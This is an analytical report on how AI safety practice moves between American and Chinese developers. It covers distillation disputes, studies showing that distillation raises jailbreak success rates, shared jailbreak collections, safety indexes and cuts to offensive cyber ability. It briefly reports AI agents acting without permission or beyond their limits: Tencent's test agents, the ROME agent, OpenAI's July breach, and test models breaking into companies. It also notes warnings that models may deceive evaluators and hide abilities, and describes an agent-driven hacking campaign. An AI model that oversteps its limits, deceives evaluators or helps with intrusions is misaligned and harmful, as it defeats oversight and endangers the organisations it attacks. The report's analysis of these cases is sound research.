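Better evidence would be an inside account of Yao asking for the limits, or a practice at Tencent that matched an unpublished one at OpenAI. Tencent measures biological ability against its own "high risk" threshold, which resembles the "High" level in OpenAI's safety rules. But OpenAI publishes those rules, so Tencent could have copied the idea without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

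Tencent also had trouble with monitoring, which was OpenAI's most painful lesson. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that, according to researchers, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no sign of deliberate targeting, said its own Hunyuan models were not involved, and promised stronger controls on agents' internet access. Yao may have had no authority over these agents, but hiring a prominent OpenAI researcher had not led the whole company to monitor its test agents.

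### Other moves

Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025, after about 17 years, to lead basic research on AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At Google he had worked on search, machine translation and the Gemini models. Pan Zizheng was an intern at the chipmaker Nvidia in 2023 before he joined DeepSeek, where he worked on its main models. Both are known for their work on making models more capable.

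Yang Yaodong is a counterexample, though he moved between universities, from King's College London to Peking University. His group there studies how to make models safe. In 2023 it released BeaverTails, a large set of questions and answers labelled by whether the answer is harmful. Because the group publishes its data, both Chinese and American developers can use it without hiring its researchers.

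The moves that make the news are a biased sample, because journalists follow senior people who build flagship models. A junior engineer who tuned safety filters at an American company could join Alibaba without anyone reporting it. Public reports therefore can't rule out that less prominent staff have taken safety know-how with them.

Researchers who change country seem to be a minority. Zegart and Johnston (2025), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. Time at an American university also doesn't teach someone how OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model before release.

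Few of the leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have left. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. Yao wrote that he left Anthropic partly because of its public statements about China, but he went to another American laboratory.

### Limits on movement

California law voids most noncompete agreements, so OpenAI had little power to stop Yao from joining Tencent. Trade-secret law still forbids a departing employee from taking documents or code. Most of what he can lawfully bring is general skill, including much tacit knowledge.

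Governments have made travel harder in both directions. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of their institutions' links to the Chinese military. In September 2025 it set a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The American restrictions may push some Chinese researchers to go home with what they have learned, while the Chinese ones reduce the short visits and conference conversations through which people also exchange unpublished know-how.

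### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes the student to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. A richer version uses the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which reveals much more than the finished text. For this, a developer needs either the teacher's weights or a service that discloses the probabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini did not disclose them.

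Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. Most leading American developers forbid customers to distil their models into competing ones, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

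| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

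CNN asked the three companies for comment that day and reported no reply (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). The companies have said little since. In July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to make K3, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company would have had to train K3 in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). That is a fair objection about Fable 5, but it doesn't address the 3.4 million earlier exchanges.

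In September the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP, according to its *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims baseless and distillation a normal practice. It added that American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). If so, distillation could pass habits between American and Chinese models in both directions.

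### Whether refusals carry over

Anthropic writes that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but it reports no test of this. Part of the claim needs no test, because a model trained on Claude's answers cannot acquire the filters that run on Anthropic's servers.

A student model could learn to refuse harmful requests from a US model's answers, but its developer would have to send harmful requests to collect the refusals, which can quickly get an account closed, as the China Media Project found at OpenAI. None of the abilities Anthropic lists concerns weapons or crime. The closest to a safety behaviour is DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which would help a model follow Chinese content rules.

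Even deliberately training a model to copy another model's refusals can make it easier to jailbreak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, sent o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three small open models on its replies. On 3,150 other harmful prompts, the jailbreak success rate rose after fine-tuning from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma 2 and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3. The rise for Meta's Llama 3, from 12.5% to 13.9%, could be due to chance. The rate for o1-mini was 3.1%.

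Zhang and colleagues suspect that the damage came from o1-mini's more nuanced replies, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. Another model classed about a third of the replies as nuanced, and removing them reduced or reversed the damage. This experiment is the closest to what a Chinese developer could do with a closed American model, since it used only the text of the answers. However, the student models were small and already had refusal training, and the researchers adjusted only about 0.5% of their parameters.

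Training on a teacher model's ordinary answers can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger safety-trained models into smaller ones using harmless instructions. Attack success on HarmBench rose from 12% to 40% for a Llama student and from 18% to 31% for a Qwen student. Safety mostly declined less when the team left out the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. A developer who distils a model for coding should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, whichever teacher it used.

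Some attitudes seem to pass from one model to another through harmless answers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to avoid harming people when that conflicted with a business goal, and another copy to accept the harm. Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. In later business scenarios, a student model trained on the cautious copy's answers avoided harm 59% of the time, compared with 31% for a student of the other copy. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher.

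Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on refusals, but this is weak evidence about whether refusals can transfer. Their two teachers refused harmful requests about equally often, so the students had no difference to pick up. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used a teacher with an unusual habit of refusing in response to a hidden trigger. Students learned little of this habit from the teacher's text and more from its token probabilities.

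A developer can transfer safety better by using the teacher model's token probabilities. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model that had learned safety during pretraining corrected a student's own answers to safety prompts, token by token. Later fine-tuning on mathematics raised the success rate of attacks on the student by 5 percentage points on average, compared with almost 12 for a model with ordinary safety training. The method needs a safe teacher whose probabilities the developer can read. Claude doesn't offer these probabilities to a Chinese laboratory, though an open-weight model could.

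The released models don't settle the question either. The American agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 partly on answers from American models, yet R1 without its filter refused far fewer of DeepSeek's own test questions than OpenAI's o1 did. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies' advisory, Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 still refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, unlike Opus 4.7. Filters on the American models may account for part of both differences in refusals.

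GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro refuse most openly malicious requests, so Anthropic's statement that protections can be "stripped out entirely" is too strong for these two models. Their refusals could come from training on American models' answers or from their developers' own safety training. A developer could find out by training the same model with and without the American answers and comparing the refusals, but it would first have to admit that it used them.

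## Forums, promises and published safety tests

When researchers change jobs or developers train on another model's answers, safety practice spreads only as a side effect, if at all. Companies and governments have also set up forums and signed commitments meant to spread it. Some of these are public promises about what a company will do. Others are channels for passing technical findings, such as a working jailbreak, to another developer's engineers. A promise may change a company's behaviour, but the company learns nothing new by signing it.

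### The Frontier Model Forum

The clearest channel for sharing safety lessons is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the forum has announced no new members since. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company is a member.

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as follows:

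- flaws in models and ways around their safeguards, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members, who share information voluntarily, had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used their sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from a defender or an attacker. That material could have helped Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 did exploit work when the request didn't sound malicious.

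This is the Forum's own account, and it gives no figures and no example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a warning. The test breaches of 2026 suggest that the channel has gaps. Anthropic, Google and Meta are all members, and each had a model break into real companies during tests run by the same contractor. If any of them noticed at the time, it could have warned the others under the agreement, but there is no sign that it did. A badly configured test network also doesn't fit neatly into the three categories, which mostly concern flaws in models and attacks on them.

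The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, but Chinese developers are unlikely to be among the first. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also use the Forum to exchange information about rivals that copy their models through distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of doing this, so Moonshot would be seeking help from companies that are trying to stop it from copying their models.

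There are barriers to membership besides nationality. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the membership rules, members must publicly acknowledge AI safety risks, disclose how they evaluate and reduce them, and be able to delay a release. Z.ai has delayed a release, but neither it nor Mistral had published a safety framework by June 2026. Mistral's chief executive also dismisses warnings about catastrophic risk.

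### The promises of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, attack their own models in search of severe risks, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Zhipu and Mistral had therefore accepted several of the five American lessons on paper by the middle of 2024. The signatories also agreed to work towards sharing information but created no body to do it.

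China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the state institute CAICT, published its own safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. They promised to test their models for serious threats, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can do. A year later, DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2 mentioned no safety tests, so the company did not keep its promise about openness.

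CAICT's tests are closer to a channel for passing safety lessons to developers. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, CAICT updated its safety benchmark every quarter, and in late 2024 it tried prompt injection and other attacks on 16 models. It did not publicly match scores to companies in those tests or in its 2025 tests of coding models, so each company learns at most about its own model.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

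The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It is a network of existing institutions, and as of June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, do test models themselves, as they did with K3.

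CnAISDA is better evidence that Western safety ideas reach China. Singer and colleagues trace it to Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, and to the Chinese experts who took part in Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and signed an American statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Those ideas therefore reached people with access to the Chinese government, but these people don't train DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models.

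Official Chinese guidance has since moved close to the lesson about monitoring agents. On 14 September 2026, China published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, written by a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, it warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. It also warns that weak monitoring or isolation can let agents act outside their intended limits. OpenAI's agents had acted outside their limits in this way two months earlier, but the warning could equally have come from Chinese experience with the ROME agent.

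### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The first session took place shortly before their September summit (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

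In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. The July breach suggests that warnings could still come late, because OpenAI took days to connect the attack with its own agents, and a government can't report an incident that the company hasn't yet recognized.

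An exchange on testing is the part of the dialogue most likely to pass on technical findings. On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that the two countries would share testing methods through the dialogue.

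Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

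By late November 2026, the dialogue was still mostly a promise to create a channel. Even a working channel might add little for Chinese engineers at first, because CAISI already publishes its findings on Chinese models, and DeepSeek or Z.ai can read them without any agreement between governments. The dialogue would help more if it included details that CAISI leaves out of its public reports, such as the attacks that worked, but neither government has said the dialogue will include them.

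### SemiAnalysis's count of published tests

It is easier to check whether companies publish safety results than whether they keep their other promises. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result specific to that model, and nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

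SemiAnalysis looked through model cards, release notes and technical reports. It counted a release only if it found a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says publicly that it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses, but that statement includes no results for V4 or any other model.

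The percentages make the underlying practice look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to the smaller versions released with it, so if a company released a model in ten sizes and published jailbreak results only for the largest, nine of the ten releases would count as having no result. The 857 releases also include 116 research models, and some of the releases date from years when few companies anywhere published safety tests.

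The strict rule about sizes is justified, however, because models from one family can behave differently, as the two gpt-oss models did when users tried to override a business's instructions. The figure of nine also doesn't depend on how many small variants the companies released. It means that the companies published a safety result by launch for an average of one model each over almost six years.

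The count has two larger gaps. Companies may have run tests that they did not publish, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, and SemiAnalysis published no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind issue safety reports with some of their major models, but Google and Meta have also released many small and research models, so the same method might give them low percentages too. The count therefore shows that Chinese companies rarely publish safety results, but not how far they trail American companies. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking the nine companies by their percentages, because the companies name and count versions differently.

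SemiAnalysis also found that, regardless of how variants are counted, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 has since covered all three, but it was published after the model's release.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades American, Chinese and European companies on the same scale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas:

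- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability
- governance and accountability
- information sharing.

Seven outside experts, one based in Beijing, read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They could decide how much each indicator counted. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six results.

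The table shows the results, whether each company signed the Seoul commitments, and whether it had published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published framework | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
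| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. The Chinese companies still did badly. Z.ai and DeepSeek did worse in the second edition than in the first, and none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework. The index does not cover Moonshot, and its evidence predates GLM-5.2, K3 and the July breaches.

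In the December edition, the reviewers noted that binding Chinese rules on content labels and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards on managing risk, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than their Western rivals on some indicators (Asia Financial). In the summer edition, they praised Z.ai for being more transparent than its Chinese peers and for its useful arrangements for responding to incidents. They praised Alibaba for doing better than expected on benchmarks and for disclosing its models' misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers. They also thought Alibaba had properly addressed an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. This is probably the ROME case, and if so, at least some safety experts abroad had noticed it.

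The summer edition gives companies less credit for following regulation. It says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they work under "rather than independent safety leadership", and it calls leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". A company can reasonably reply that obeying binding rules is worth more than writing voluntary ones, especially since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

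### Whether the index rewards publication

Critics often object that such an index measures how much companies publish. The institute partly concedes this. It relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies say about themselves, and admits that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. Only one of the six areas, current harms, focuses on how models and safeguards perform. A company that tested carefully and published nothing would score badly in most of the others.

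Some indicators are even further from safety practice. Companies get credit for signing commitments, for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey for the summer edition.

The current-harms column is the most useful check on the overall grades. Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C- there, well above their overall scores and ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral, even though one indicator covers whether a developer stops users from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, which is very hard to do with open weights. The column also covers privacy, military work and past incidents, so it does not measure model behaviour alone. One reviewer, for example, criticised Meta's record on child safety.

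The objection is weaker when the question is how lessons spread, because developers can learn only from tests that others publish or share. Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. The index measures what companies contribute to one another reasonably well, though it is a poor guide to how safe their models are.

### Whether signing makes a difference

The index allows a rough test of whether companies that signed in Seoul behave better than those that did not. The seven signatories average 1.45 on the summer score, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. But the whole difference comes from four signatories. The other three, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, average 0.62, slightly below the non-signatories. The comparison also favours signatories a little, because signing is one of the indicators.

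Frameworks are a fairer test, because every signatory promised to publish one. Five of the seven signatories have done so, and neither of the non-signatories has. The promise can account for at most two of those five, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Of the four signatories that still had to write one, Meta and xAI did, but Z.ai and Mistral did not.

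Tests of the models also suggest that signing made little difference. On HELM AIR, Alibaba's Qwen scored higher than the models of two signatories, Meta and Z.ai. However, Z.ai's later GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These tests compared single models and used different methods, so they can't rule out a small benefit from signing.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum matches the grades much better. The four members in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, took the top four places and average 2.07, while the other five companies average 0.64. Shared jailbreaks and test data may have helped the members, but most of the gap probably existed before any sharing. The Forum admits only companies that already acknowledge the risks and publish how they handle them, and companies earn higher grades in the index for doing the same things. Meta also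 scored below Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms, although it has had access to the channel since 2025.

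## Chinese developers cut offensive cyber ability in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Moonshot and Tencent made their new models worse at hacking by removing hacking material from their training. None of the pledges in Seoul or Beijing had called for reducing a model's abilities. In the same weeks, Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship model. Ding and Anderson link these releases to a draft rule from China's Ministry of Commerce that would ban exports of some offensive AI tools. The order of events only partly supports that link.

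| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | AISI sees a jump in cyber ability in GPT-5.5 and in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations |
| July | AISI estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks |
| August | Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3 for security work |
| 16 October | The Commerce Ministry publishes its draft |
| 17 October | Hackers linked to China start a campaign that runs mostly on a DeepSeek model |
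| 24 October | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro |
| 29 October | CrowdStrike, an American security company, reports the campaign |
| 4 November | Tencent releases Hy4 |
| 16 November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max |

### How close open-weight models had come

Anthropic's restrictions on a closed model protect the public only until someone publishes the weights of a model with similar skills. AISI treats the time in between as a chance for defenders to prepare. In July it estimated this gap at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test.

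AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a web application or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network it later used to test K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in cyber work, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on this test. AISI's range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

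The true gap may be a little smaller, since AISI did not tune the open models for cyber work. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jump. K3 had not done so by late July.

### The models that attackers use

AISI estimated that a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said in August that Chinese state-linked hackers favoured DeepSeek because it was cheap, fairly powerful and poorly guarded, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 had seen no attacks using K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

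CrowdStrike's report describes such an attack by a group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX, an open-source program that gives a language model a command line and divides a break-in among several agents. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, and the agents did the rest (Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026)). In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies.

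The number of victims is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026).

In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the cost per token of AISI's test runs, that would cost roughly $17 with V4 Pro and $1,200 with Opus 4.5, though the group may have used another DeepSeek model. Vapor Panda also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify, and the ARTEX documentation suggests that the framework can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

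Many of the techniques were old. Against a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 mail-server export containing keys that apparently nobody had changed since, and the agents used those keys to read mailboxes. A model trained without exploit code could probably have done the same. At a pharmaceutical company, however, the agents combined two software flaws to get into an administrator's account, which is closer to the skill that Moonshot and Tencent tried to reduce.

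The campaign cannot have prompted the ministry's draft or Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro. It began the day after the ministry published the draft, and CrowdStrike reported it five days after Moonshot's announcement. TeamT5's warning came early enough to have prompted either.

### The draft export ban

The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. It would ban the export of 14, including AI that generates and alters malicious code, and require an export licence for the other 26, including AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Ministry said that malicious-code tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, and could threaten everyone's security if hostile groups obtained them.

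The strongest general models would also need licences. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any of which is enough: 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the first threshold and only four above the second, including K3. The third is so loose that a model might need a licence because it ranks among the safest.

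These licences should not stop open releases. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, and it excluded technology that is already public and foreign customers' use of Chinese models through an API or an app. Companies have had to register covered exports since 16 October, but registration seems quick. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, citing a social media account of China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

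The ban on malicious-code technology is a bigger worry for developers. The ministry's answers leave open whether the ban would cover a general coding model that can write malware. If it would, an automatic licence would not help, because the catalogue allows no export of banned technology. A company planning to publish weights would then have a good reason to make its model worse at hacking, even before the rule was final.

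The draft would do little against campaigns like Vapor Panda's if the group works from China, because running a Chinese model there involves no export. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets. If so, the draft is partly meant to keep those abilities from foreigners, and a developer could comply fully without weakening Chinese hackers.

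Public comment on the rule closed on 15 November, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国技术出口禁限目录将增列部分AI、生物医药、光伏技术*, and Ding and Anderson still described it as a draft two days later. China's economic planning agency said earlier in November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, so more requirements may follow.

### What the companies removed

Moonshot found cyber material in the text for a middle stage of K3.1 Pro's training and in the model's reinforcement learning tasks, which included vulnerability research. It removed this material and kept general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

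K3.1 Pro then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. The filtered model thus failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor, K3, as The Indian Express notes. The cuts therefore limited the improvement in hacking ability from K3 to K3.1 Pro but did not reverse it.

Moonshot concedes that the model can still identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models (ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026)). That ability is useful to defenders. Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws would have shown whether the model kept its defensive skill while its offensive skill fell, but the published test combines the two into one score.

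Moonshot's stated goal is also modest: "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model one month behind the best closed model would meet it, but AISI is concerned that today's best abilities will soon be available without safeguards. Each stronger American model also raises the level of cyber capability that Moonshot can release while meeting its goal.

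Outsiders with the weights can test K3.1 Pro, but they cannot measure the reduction without the unfiltered version. The cut would not stop a determined attacker, who could retrain the model on the plentiful attack code that is public. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but is not perfect.

Tencent kept material on finding and fixing software flaws in its training data but excluded material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Sunil and Baptista. Some of the excluded work is also defensive. Security staff reverse-engineer malware to learn what it does, so Hy4 may be worse at some of the tasks defenders most need.

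Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* adds that Hy4 knows a good deal of biology but is weaker than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments. These reports give Tencent's conclusions without scores, so they are harder to check than Moonshot's comparison.

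Ding and Anderson also list Alibaba among the companies that reduced offensive ability, but more detailed accounts describe a different approach. Alibaba put strict cyber guardrails on Qwen4-Max and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Overnight*. Guardrails don't necessarily reduce what a model can do, but they suit Qwen4-Max because Alibaba controls access to it.

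### Why they did it

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the ministry published the draft. That is hardly enough time to filter the data and repeat the later training of a model with nearly three trillion parameters, so Moonshot almost certainly decided on the cuts earlier. But the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so Moonshot may have known what was coming, and its early decision is not good evidence that it acted on its own. Ruling out the state's influence would require showing that Moonshot planned the cuts before that consultation.

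Tencent's decision may be easier to date, because a preview of Hy4 was in wide use by early September. If the preview is weak at reverse engineering and exploit work, Tencent limited the training at least six weeks before the draft. If only the November version is weak, the draft is a more likely cause.

DeepSeek's behavior is evidence against the state having ordered the cuts. Attackers were known to prefer its models, so it had the most to fear from the ban, yet Ding and Anderson do not list it among the companies that reduced offensive ability. It released V4.1 Flash one day after the draft and completed its registration without reported trouble. An order passed on during the consultation should have reached DeepSeek too. The state may still have influenced Moonshot and Tencent through a hint that DeepSeek ignored.

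Safety work that the draft did not require would be better evidence that companies had learned from the American record. Tencent's biology tests only partly meet this standard, because the draft also bans exports of pathogen technology, though it lists this under biomedicine, not AI. Alibaba's work on chemical and nuclear misuse is clearer evidence, since the new items cover only AI, biomedicine and solar power. Alibaba also did not need Qwen4-Max's cyber guardrails to comply, because foreign customers use the model through Alibaba's service, which the draft does not cover. It may have added them because it worried about misuse or business customers expect them.

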